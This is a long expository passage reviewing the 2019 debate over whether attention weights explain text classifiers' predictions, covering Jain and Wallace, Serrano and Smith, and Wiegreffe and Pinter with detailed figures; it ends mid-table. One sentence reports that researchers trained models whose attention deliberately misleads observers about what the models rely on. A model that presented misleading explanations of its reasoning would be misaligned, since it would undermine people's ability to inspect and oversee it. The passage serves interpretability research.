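Most of Jain and Wallace's results come from a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which processes the text in both directions, like Bahdanau and colleagues' encoder. A single attention layer takes a weighted sum of the BiLSTM's hidden states, and a final layer computes the prediction from that sum.

They trained this model to sort film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital discharge summaries into two classes. The texts range from single sentences of about 19 words, in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of film reviews, to discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also tested question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

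Jain and Wallace's first measure of a word's importance is a gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention the heat-map shows for it.

The second measure, leave-one-out, is the change in the predicted probabilities when the model runs again without the word. The attention weights can change in this second run, so leave-one-out doesn't depend on the decision to hold them fixed.

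To compare attention with either measure, they ranked the words of a text both ways and computed Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of words:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Four words form six pairs. If two rankings order five of the pairs the same way and one differently, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means the two rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order.

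### The agreement was weak, and the encoder made a difference

Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model for comparison. Its encoder, which produces the vectors for the attention layer, processes each word's embedding separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. The model then takes the attention-weighted average of these vectors.

| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
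|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AG News, world news | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

Attention and gradients order about 70% of word pairs the same way in the BiLSTM, and about 85% in the averaging model, for the negative sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For the baseball posts, the BiLSTM's figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

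These averages hide a lot of variation between texts. Among the negative sentences, the standard deviation of tau is 0.21, so values of 0.2 and 0.6 are both common. A reader can't tell from the weights in one heat-map whether agreement for that text is high or low.

The baseball figure may be low partly because the task barely requires learned attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retrained the BiLSTM with equal weights on every word, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on the newsgroup posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. When equal weights work almost as well, training does little to make the learned weights informative. This can't fully explain the low figure, though, because equal weights reduced performance just as little on AG News, where tau was 0.42 for world news. Wiegreffe and Pinter are the best-known critics of Jain and Wallace's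 other experiment, which changed the attention weights themselves, but they call the correlation results "convincing".

### Why the contrast points to the encoder

Some algebra shows why the averaging model does so much better. With the weights held fixed, a word at position t can affect the averaging model's output only through its own vector. Its gradient importance is therefore

importance(t) = α(t) × |s(t)|,

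where α(t) is its attention weight and s(t) measures how strongly the output responds to a change in that word's vector. The attention weight is a factor in the very measure that Jain and Wallace compare it with. Some agreement is almost guaranteed, unless s(t) varies so much between words that it swamps the weights.

In the BiLSTM, changing one word can change the hidden states at every position, so the effects arrive through all of them:

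importance(t) = |Σ α(i) × s(i, t)|,

where s(i, t) measures how strongly the output responds to the change that word t causes in the vector at position i. The word's own weight appears in only one term of the sum. Suppose that "dreadful" strongly affects the hidden state at the full stop, and that the full stop has most of the attention weight. The gradient then correctly assigns the importance to "dreadful", but the heat-map highlights the full stop.

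Jain and Wallace offer this mixing as a hypothesis, and they expected the simple encoder to do better for roughly this reason. Their leave-one-out comparison matters more than the gradient result, which the algebra partly guarantees. It actually deletes each input and lets the attention weights change, and the averaging model's tau is still about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's on average.

The averaging model's performance on the classification tasks was comparable to the BiLSTM's, so being a worse classifier doesn't explain its better agreement either. The comparison is less useful for question answering, where the averaging model did markedly worse than the BiLSTM. For example, in synthetic stories whose answers depend on two sentences, tau was 0.84 for the averaging model and 0.17 for the BiLSTM, but we learn little from a faithful-looking trace of a model that can't do the task.

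Still, swapping the encoder changes more than the amount of mixing. A BiLSTM is also a more complicated function of its input, so a gradient, which describes only the effect of tiny changes, may be a worse guide to how much each word matters. The leave-one-out result reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because a trained model may respond strangely to a sentence with a word missing.

### Do irrelevant words drag tau down?

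Tau counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a long text hardly matter. An IMDB review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and the ranking of "of" against "the" counts as much as the ranking of "dreadful" against "the".

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give an extreme example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two explanations score "great" far above the other words, at 1.00 and 0.80. One scores the remaining six words from 0.01 up to 0.06, and the other scores them from 0.06 down to 0.01. The two heat-maps would look alike, but 15 of the 21 word pairs are in opposite orders, so tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

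Jain and Wallace knew about this problem but gave two reasons to doubt that noise from irrelevant words explains why attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out in the BiLSTM. First, the noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but they usually agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Second, the noise should also have lowered attention's agreement with these measures in the averaging model, but that agreement was much higher.

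These answers make it unlikely that noise explains everything, but they don't show how much it does explain. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they may rank even the unimportant words similarly. In the averaging model, the attention weight is a factor in the importance of every word, even the unimportant ones. In both cases, the ranking of unimportant words could be less noisy than when we compare a BiLSTM's attention with its gradients.

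Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with the other measures only on the most important words, but testing this requires deciding how many words to include. In *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, a student paper from the University of Amsterdam, Neely and Schouten (2020) avoided this choice by training BiLSTMs whose attention sets many weights to exactly zero and comparing only the words with non-zero weights. For negative sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, tau between attention and gradients rose from 0.31 over all words to 0.82 over those words.

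That is a large rise, but it depended on how the model computed its scores. The 0.82 comes from a model that scores each vector with a small network, as Bahdanau and colleagues' did. With dot-product scores, tau for the same sentences was only 0.26, and for positive sentences it was 0.03. Even the 0.82 has a standard deviation of 0.40, so agreement must have been poor for a fair number of sentences. Attention can pick out the important words in some of these models, but we can't assume it does in a new one.

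### The yardsticks disagree with one another

Low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients measure importance well. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard either of their measures, gradients and leave-one-out, as ground truth. Leave-one-out, for example, underrates a repeated word, because deleting one "dreadful" leaves the other in place. They argue that attention's poor agreement with several measures whose meaning is clear should still worry anyone who relies on attention. They also admit that any threshold for sufficient agreement is subjective.

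Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested how well five attribution methods agree with one another. Three were LIME; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one; and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The other two were approximations of SHAP, which divides credit for the prediction among the words. The researchers applied all five to 500 test examples from each of five datasets, using Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. This table gives the average tau, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other.

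| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agree less with attention than with one another, which supports Jain and Wallace's reasoning for the kind of model they studied. For DistilBERT, a transformer, Neely and colleagues combined the attention weights across layers to get one score per word. The attribution methods agree with these scores slightly better than they agree with one another. If low agreement showed that an explanation was unfaithful, at most one of the attribution methods could be faithful to DistilBERT, and we couldn't tell which.

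Even for the BiLSTM, the pattern depends on the task. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's agreement with DeepLIFT is only 0.17, compared with 0.32 for attention. SNLI was also the only dataset where Jain and Wallace found that leave-one-out agreed no better with gradients than with attention.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading explanations by how well they agree with each other. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the extended version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues also question whether a single correct ranking of the inputs exists. If two words contradict each other and the model's answer depends on the contradiction, neither word is obviously more important. Two methods could then rank them differently without either misrepresenting the model.

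Some of the disagreement comes from measuring it with tau. The 2022 paper shows a film review for which DistilBERT's heat-maps look similar across methods, yet the average tau is 0.01. Jukić and colleagues found higher agreement when they used Pearson's correlation instead, but the methods still didn't agree well. For DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients rose only from 0.13 to 0.27.

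The agreement between two methods can also vary widely between studies. On BiLSTMs trained on IMDB reviews, Neely and colleagues report a tau of 0.73 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, whereas Jukić and colleagues report 0.28 for the same methods and design. The two studies used different word embeddings and different selections of reviews, so such details may matter a lot. This variation makes a correlation of 0.40 between attention and gradients hard to interpret.

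### Removing items at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith tested the more modest claim that attention weights show which vectors matter to the part of the network after the attention layer. They did not treat another attribution method as the standard. Their test does not depend on which words a vector contains information about. If attention weights fail even this test, they can hardly rank the original words reliably.

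They set the attention weights of the chosen items to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and ran only the final layer again. Without this rescaling (renormalisation), the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the final layer was not trained on such small inputs. Deleting A from the three-item example rescaled the weights of B and C in the same way.

The effect of removing one item has a simple form. If the item has weight w and value vector v, and the original read was r, then

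new read − old read = w/(1 − w) × (r − v).

An item's effect grows with both its weight and the distance between its vector and the blend. An item with a large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its vector is close to the blend.

Serrano and Smith trained models to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half of the models had a single attention layer over all the words of a text. The others combined words into sentence vectors and then used a final attention layer over the sentences. There were 24 models, one for each combination of the two designs, three kinds of encoder and four datasets, and 16 of them had an encoder that mixed information between positions. Serrano and Smith removed items only at the final attention layer.

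### What happens when the top item goes

The first test compared removing the item with the largest attention weight to removing a random item from the same text. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more. When it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. So the weights carry information about an item's importance to the output.

Removing the top item often changed the probabilities by almost the same amount as removing a random item, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the top sentence changed the decision for about 9% of the Yahoo questions and 14% of the IMDB reviews. Removing a random sentence changed about 2% of the Yahoo decisions, so the top sentence was several times more likely to matter. Serrano and Smith were still surprised that removing it changed so few Yahoo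 decisions, because the texts average only about six sentences.

Redundant evidence may partly explain this, as they point out. A question about sport may have several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the model can still identify it without any one of them, even if it used them all.

### Removing items until the decision changes

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items cumulatively, starting with the largest attention weight and working down the ranking until the model's decision changed. If several sentences support the same topic and attention ranks them all highly, this procedure removes them together, and the decision should change early.

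Ideally, the study would have compared the number of items removed with the smallest number that could change the decision. Finding that smallest number means testing every possible set of sentences to remove, and a 16-sentence review has 65,535. The study instead removed items in the order given by other rankings. If another ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, then attention didn't identify the smallest set.

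Three alternatives to ranking items by attention weight were random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each item's attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often needed fewer items than random order to change the decision. But in ten of the 16 models with encoders, ranking by the gradient alone needed fewer items than attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient needed fewer items outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

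The objection that gradients aren't ground truth is weaker here than it was against Jain and Wallace's correlations. Serrano and Smith use the gradient only to choose an order of removal, then test that order by carrying out the removals. A smaller set that changes the decision is a counterexample to the attention ranking, however the set was found. Redundancy doesn't explain the gap between the two rankings either, since both are tested on the same redundant sentences.

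A better objection is that the test favours the gradient ranking. The gradient has a sign, so it ranks items that support the winning class first and items that count against it last. An attention weight is never negative, so a sentence that gets a high weight as evidence for a different class can rank at the top. Removing that sentence strengthens the original decision and delays the change of decision that the test measures. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that high weights might instead mark items that push towards any of the classes, which their test doesn't measure well. They refute the claim that the most attended items keep the decision in place, which is the usual reading of a heat-map but not the only possible one.

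The gradient ranking wasn't better in every respect. In an appendix test that removed only the top item of each ranking, removing the gradient's top item changed the decision less often than removing attention's in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient's advantage therefore came mainly from texts where several items had to be removed to change the decision. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gave a better top item than attention alone in all 24 models, so the weight and the gradient each seem to contain information that the other lacks.

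Many decisions also changed very late, and for some combinations of model and ranking, the typical text kept its label until nearly every item was gone. This was most striking in the models with attention over single words, where a text can have hundreds of items but the softmax typically gives sizeable weights to only a few. The decision often stayed the same after all the heavily weighted words were removed, and changed only when the procedure reached words with tiny weights. A list of several hundred words would be of little use as an explanation, even if no smaller set could change the decision.

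### What the two experiments support together

Serrano and Smith's encoder comparison strengthens the case for Jain and Wallace's mixing hypothesis. In the models with attention over words, Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, which mixes each word with at most two neighbours on either side. Decisions then changed after far fewer removals. Without any encoder, the number fell further, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. They conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many positions. Removing a few of those positions then leaves most of the evidence in place.

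Part of this difference may have nothing to do with attention. The models without an encoder were more fragile in general, since random removals also changed their decisions sooner. But fragility alone wouldn't explain why attention caught up with gradients as a way to rank inputs. Jain and Wallace found the same dependence on the encoder with other datasets and a different kind of measurement, so mixing is probably a large part of the cause.

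The studies test different steps of the inference from a heat-map. Jain and Wallace tested the whole route from a word to the output and found that a BiLSTM's attention weights rank the words' importance poorly. Serrano and Smith tested only the last step, from a stored vector to the output, which the encoder's mixing of words does not affect. Attention weights identified the important vectors better than chance, but they often missed the ones that kept the decision from changing. Tracing each vector back to its words would therefore not be enough to fix the explanation.

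Together they justify testing an item because it has a large attention weight, for instance by removing it, but not reporting the item as the cause of the decision without such a test. They don't show that attention is always uninformative, since it ranked items fairly well in the models with little or no mixing.

Neither study tested a transformer, but the caution has carried over to language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found nearly identical attention patterns whether or not a model obeyed an instruction to avoid a word.

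## If different attention gives the same answer, is the explanation refuted?

The weak correlations with gradients and leave-one-out were only half of Jain and Wallace's case against attention. In the other half, they changed a trained model's attention weights by hand and recorded what happened to the output. Their argument runs as follows:

- If attention weights explain an output, very different weights should lead to a different output.
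- Very different weights often lead to nearly the same output.
- Therefore, the weights that the model computed don't explain its output.

Jain and Wallace's opening example is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". A BiLSTM gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and its attention weights made "waste" look responsible for that score. Jain and Wallace then constructed weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so a heat-map that highlights either is misleading.

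### Shuffling the weights

To find out how often this happens, Jain and Wallace first tried random changes. They ran each text through the network, kept the hidden states, shuffled the attention weights among the positions and recomputed the output. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and took the median change in the prediction. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class. For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006.

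If the original weights are nearly equal, shuffling them changes very little, so we learn nothing from a stable prediction. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in the prediction against the largest weight in each text. In many texts, one word had a large weight and the prediction still barely changed, although a heat-map of the weights would seem to show that this word explained the prediction.

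### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They call these weights adversarial attention. To compare two sets of weights, a and b, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ a(i) ln(a(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ b(i) ln(b(i)/m(i)),

where m(i) is the average of a(i) and b(i). The divergence is zero for identical weights. If a and b put their weight on entirely different positions, each ratio that counts is 2, and the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. For a sense of scale, take the three-item example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on A, B and C. Swapping the weights of A and C gives a divergence of about 0.25.

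The search allowed the prediction to change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. An optimiser adjusted several candidate sets of weights at once to make them differ from the original weights and from one another, with a penalty for changing the prediction by more than the limit. Jain and Wallace recorded the largest divergence from the original weights among the candidates that stayed within the limit.

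For many texts, this divergence was close to the maximum. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for concentrated weights to be harder to replace.

The limit of 0.01 on changes in probability is loose when the model is confident. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a raw score of about 6.2 before the final squashing function, and any raw score above 4.4 keeps the probability within 0.01 of that value. The adversarial weights can therefore lower the raw score by more than a quarter and still count as leaving the prediction unchanged.

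### The exception for diabetes

Results on one dataset, where the task was to identify patients with diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, were what defenders of attention would hope for. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. For records without diabetes, however, the search found very different ones.

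Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify a diabetic patient almost with certainty, so the prediction changes sharply if the model doesn't attend to them. A record without diabetes has no corresponding words, so the model finds no evidence of the disease wherever it attends. This explanation seems right, and it suggests that attention weights are tied to an output when the evidence is in a few places and nothing else can replace it. Jain and Wallace call this case "the exception rather than the rule" in their data.

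### One explanation does not exclude another

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the first premise. Attention provides an explanation, they write, and the existence of a different one doesn't make it false.

The three-item example supports them. The next layer used only the second number of the read, which was 0.58, with 0.49 from B and 0.09 from C. Weights of 0.42 on A, 0 on B and 0.58 on C would give the same second number, but all of it would come from C, whose value vector is (0, 1). B still supplied most of the number in the original run, and the new weights only show that C could have supplied it instead.

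Alternatives like this are also very easy to find. In Jain and Wallace's two-class models, the raw score is

score = Σ α(t) × s(t),

where α(t) is the attention weight at position t and s(t) is the score that the vector at that position would get on its own. An average IMDB review has 179 words and so 179 weights. They have to sum to one and reproduce the score, which leaves 177 directions in which they can vary. If one vector scores higher than the whole review and another scores lower, some mixture of just those two reproduces the prediction exactly. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it no surprise that the search succeeded, especially since it treated each text separately.

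So the mere existence of adversarial weights is poor evidence against an explanation, but the shuffling results are stronger evidence. Someone who sees "waste" highlighted will probably infer that the prediction would have been different if the model had weighted other words more heavily. A median change of 0.006 over 100 random shuffles undermines that inference in a way that a few carefully chosen exceptions do not. With the hidden states unchanged, almost any weighting would have led to a negative prediction, so although the weight was concentrated on "waste", this made little difference to the result.

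The word "waste" may still have been important. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so attention to either position may produce the same verdict because of the same word. Jain and Wallace say that the two words can't both be responsible. They are right to object to the heat-maps, but each vector could be sufficient for the verdict.

How unique an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if it only has to be plausible, other accounts don't matter, and people need to judge its plausibility. If it has to show how the inputs led to the output, they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness is well-defined. They agree that when a model can produce many diverse sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention doesn't tell us how it got from input to output, but they dispute whether Jain and Wallace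 showed that a *model* can do this.

### Weights that no model computed

The dispute over the second premise concerns where the alternative weights come from. The module that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this module and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any single set of parameters would produce those weights across a dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the alternatives are not equally good explanations, because the reason for trusting attention was the weights' connection to training.

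Ju and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument, quoted in the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022). They say that a network with altered weights is no longer a trained model, so altering the weights is "meaningless".

That objection goes too far. The final layer is the same trained layer whatever weights we feed into it, so shuffling the weights shows how much its output depends on them. Serrano and Smith also altered weights by hand to remove items, and learned something about the final layer. But the objection does limit what Jain and Wallace can claim, because "if the model had attended to 'was'" may describe a state that no input could produce in that model. Jain and Wallace concede that their adversarial weights may be very unlikely under the trained attention module.

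Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with four tests, using the same BiLSTM design and six of the same two-class datasets. In slides for a talk on the paper, they said that if attention were a faithful explanation, they would expect the model to need attention to perform well, the weights to be hard to manipulate, and the weights to still be useful outside the network that computed them.

### Does the task need attention at all?

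In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models with equal attention weights, which barely lowered performance on the newsgroup posts. On AG News, the F1 score fell from 0.964 with learned attention to 0.960 with equal weights. It fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

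They then excluded AG News and the newsgroup posts from the remaining tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They argue that if a model doesn't need attention for a task, easily changed attention weights on that task aren't evidence against attention in general.

Training a network with equal attention weights is a sensible way to filter datasets, but it is a weaker test of a particular model. That network learned its other parameters to suit the equal weights, so its success shows only that a network can do without learned attention. The original network may still rely on it. Making the original network's attention weights equal without retraining would test this more directly.

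The exclusion also partly supports Jain and Wallace. An attention heat-map for an AG News article will look no less informative than one for a hospital record. They were warning people who use such heat-maps without first checking whether attention contributed to the model's predictions.

### How much do the weights vary anyway?

Two networks trained on the same data will differ somewhat because training starts from random numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random starting points and compared their attention weights with those of the original. This gave them a baseline for judging whether Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were unusually different.

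On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the attention weights stayed surprisingly similar from one training run to the next, although attention hardly improved performance there. On the diabetes records, ordinary retraining already produced widely different weights for patients without the disease, so very different adversarial weights for those patients are less impressive.

This defends attention against the charge that someone had to tamper with it to get a different heat-map. But a doctor who wants to know what in the record supports the prediction has a problem if two equally good models highlight different passages. Each heat-map might be faithful to its own model, yet the doctor would learn little about the patient from either.

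### A trained adversary

The most direct reply to Jain and Wallace was to look for a whole model with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text, the training minimised

prediction difference − λ × attention difference.

The prediction difference is the total variation distance. The attention difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, from which the Jensen-Shannon divergence is built. λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. This adversary must use the same parameters for every text, so it has far less freedom than a separate search for each text.

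It still succeeded. For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 score among those whose attention diverged from the original's by at least 0.4 on average.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in prediction | Average divergence of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
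| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter also report results for λ = 0, where the second network only had to copy the original's predictions. On IMDB, its predictions differed from the original's by 0.011 on average, and its attention diverged by 0.043. Comparing these results with the figures above shows that raising the divergence almost tenfold increased the average change in prediction by only 0.003.

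With a larger λ, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.691, which means its weights had almost no overlap with the originals, but its F1 score was still 0.885. The diabetes adversary also reached the maximum divergence, but its F1 score fell to 0.643, lower than with equal weights. In the results for each class, performance fell early for patients with diabetes, which agrees with the exception Jain and Wallace found.

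Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in prediction against the divergence as λ increased. If attention were hard to manipulate, the predictions should change as soon as the attention weights began to move. For most datasets they didn't, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had found larger divergences for smaller changes in prediction than any trained adversary achieved, so Wiegreffe and Pinter think the search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. They illustrate the difference with a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The text-by-text search moved all of the weight to a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several words.

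The objection that no model would compute such weights doesn't apply to the trained adversary, which does compute them. But the adversary is a different model from the original, and the attention of both could be faithful, just as two people can reach the same answer by different methods and each describe their own method truthfully. The result therefore doesn't refute the original's heat-map as an account of the original. However, because it shows that a network can be trained to attend almost anywhere and still be right just as often, it does refute a common reason for trusting heat-maps, which is that a network trained to give the right answers must have learned to attend to the right words.

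Such training can also be used to deceive. Bibal and colleagues report that Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models whose attention misleads observers about what the models rely on.

### Do the weights help a simpler network?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test produced the result most favorable to attention. They built a simple network, much like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, in which they could replace learned attention with fixed weights from elsewhere during both training and testing. If the BiLSTM's weights mark the informative words, they should help a network that doesn't use context. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

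| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself. On IMDB, it matched the BiLSTM. The gain on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank was only 0.007, but the consistent improvement across datasets rules out the idea that the BiLSTM's weights are arbitrary.

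The simple network did very poorly on both sets of film reviews when it used the adversary's weights. Its F1 score on IMDB was 0.700, and a classifier that labelled every review positive would get about 0.67, so the network had learned almost nothing. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it scored 0.592, which is lower than such a classifier would get.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial weights are "usually completely incapable" of guiding the simple network. Their table supports this for only two of the four datasets. On the diabetes records, the adversary's weights did better than equal weights, and for anaemia they gave the best score. Wiegreffe and Pinter call anaemia an outlier because most of its examples are positive, positive records tend to contain a few indicative words, and the adversary's attention stayed somewhat closer to the original's on this dataset.

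The guide test also used different adversaries from those in the previous table. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose a larger λ, which gave average divergences between 0.576 and 0.646. On the diabetes records, this stronger adversary's F1 score fell to 0.690, so its weights may be poor guides partly because it was a worse model. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report how well the milder adversaries, which matched the original's performance on every dataset but one, work as guides.

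### Does being useful elsewhere make the weights faithful?

Suppose we ignored the BiLSTM and took weights from a dictionary of emotional words, with high weights for words like "dreadful" and "brilliant" and low weights for everything else. These weights would probably guide the simple network well on film reviews, but they would reveal nothing about the BiLSTM because they weren't derived from it. Success in the guide test shows that the highlighted words help predict the correct label, which is a fact about the language of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter come close to saying so when they describe the result as a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent", but a faithful explanation has to depend on the model.

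The scoring has the same weakness, because Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how often the guided network gave the correct label, not how often it agreed with the BiLSTM. When the BiLSTM gets a review wrong, weights that reflect its reasoning should lead the guided network to the same mistake, which lowers the F1 score. Measuring agreement with the BiLSTM, especially on its errors, would have come closer to testing faithfulness, but it would not have been conclusive, since two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

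At the setting used for the guide test, the IMDB adversary classified reviews with an F1 score of 0.905, using the same attention weights that were almost useless to the simple network. Those weights are still an exact record of how the adversary combined its vectors. The two models' results probably differ because the adversary's BiLSTM had carried the sentiment to positions whose own words express little of it. The simple network receives only those words, so it misses the sentiment.

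If attention weights fail the guide test, a heat-map over words may therefore be misleading. Passing the test is less informative. The original BiLSTM attends to positions with informative words, but we don't know whether it uses those words or other information in the vectors at those positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's results undermine one part of Jain and Wallace's argument, the suggestion that alternative weights are just as good an explanation as the original ones. On film reviews, at least, the original weights highlight words that make sense as evidence, unlike the adversarial ones. This makes the original weights more plausible, but the guide test can't show whether they are also more faithful.

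### What both sides accept

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published part of their reply as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response. In the revised version, Jain and Wallace concede that several explanations may be valid at once, although they would still prefer a model to highlight all of them. They also limit their conclusions mainly to recurrent encoders and say that other kinds of attention may behave differently.

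Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results and confirm that adversarial models exist for some tasks. They write that this should "provide pause" to anyone who hopes to find the one true explanation of a model in its attention. In their 2020 summary for a general audience, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they say that alternative weights are less common than others had claimed, and that nobody can say with certainty what we can learn from attention weights about models in general. They recommend testing each model and task separately.

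In practice, the two sides are close, since neither would accept an untested heat-map as a faithful explanation. But Jain and Wallace would treat standard attention as unexplanatory until someone designs a better kind, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept it as an explanation where it passes their tests. Because the guide test establishes so little about faithfulness, Jain and Wallace's default seems safer for anyone who needs to know what a particular model relied on.

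### How later researchers read the dispute

Summaries have tended to overstate the results in both directions. Bibal and colleagues write that shuffling the weights doesn't affect the prediction except in rare cases, whereas Jain and Wallace said only that it "often" has little effect. In the opposite direction, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, say that training an adversary "proved difficult and task-dependent". It did depend on the task, but the adversary mostly succeeded, matching the original network's F1 score on three of four datasets with clearly different attention.

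Bibal and colleagues' survey describes later work by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that attention behaves differently in models that classify a single text and models whose output depends on a second sequence, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a single text, attention acted like a gate that only scales its inputs, and its weights didn't explain the output. With two sequences, changing the learned weights made performance much worse. Similarly, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's results, randomly shuffling the weights affected question answering over CNN news articles, the task with the most possible answers, much more than the other tasks. A model can easily reproduce a two-class label with the wrong weights, but to pick one name out of a long article it usually has to read the right place.

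Even there, an adversary can find loopholes. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights moved to another occurrence of the correct answer. One synthetic story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. A model can answer "garden" from either sentence, although only the second supports that answer.

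Other researchers questioned whether the dispute could be settled. Bibal and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2020), who thought the debate was premature because the field had no good definition of an explanation or way to evaluate one. They also cite Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), who argue that attention weights alone can't explain a model's behaviour causally, because their effect on the output can't be isolated from the rest of the network. This argument counts against inferring a cause directly from a heat-map, but it doesn't rule out experiments that change the weights, as long as we describe the result as the effect of those weights together with particular vectors and a particular final layer.

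Theory hasn't decided the matter either. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

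## Why can a heavily read position have little effect?

In the 2019 experiments, researchers could often remove or shift most of the attention weight without changing the output much. Several mechanisms can produce this result. In some cases the model makes little use of what it reads, and in others it does use it but something else makes up for the loss. We can't determine which is happening from the weights alone.

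### A weight leaves out what the model reads

Suppose a classifier scores a film review by adding up the contributions of three words, where a positive score means a favourable review. Each word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by an amount determined by its value vector.

| Word | Attention weight | Worth to the score | Contribution | Score without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
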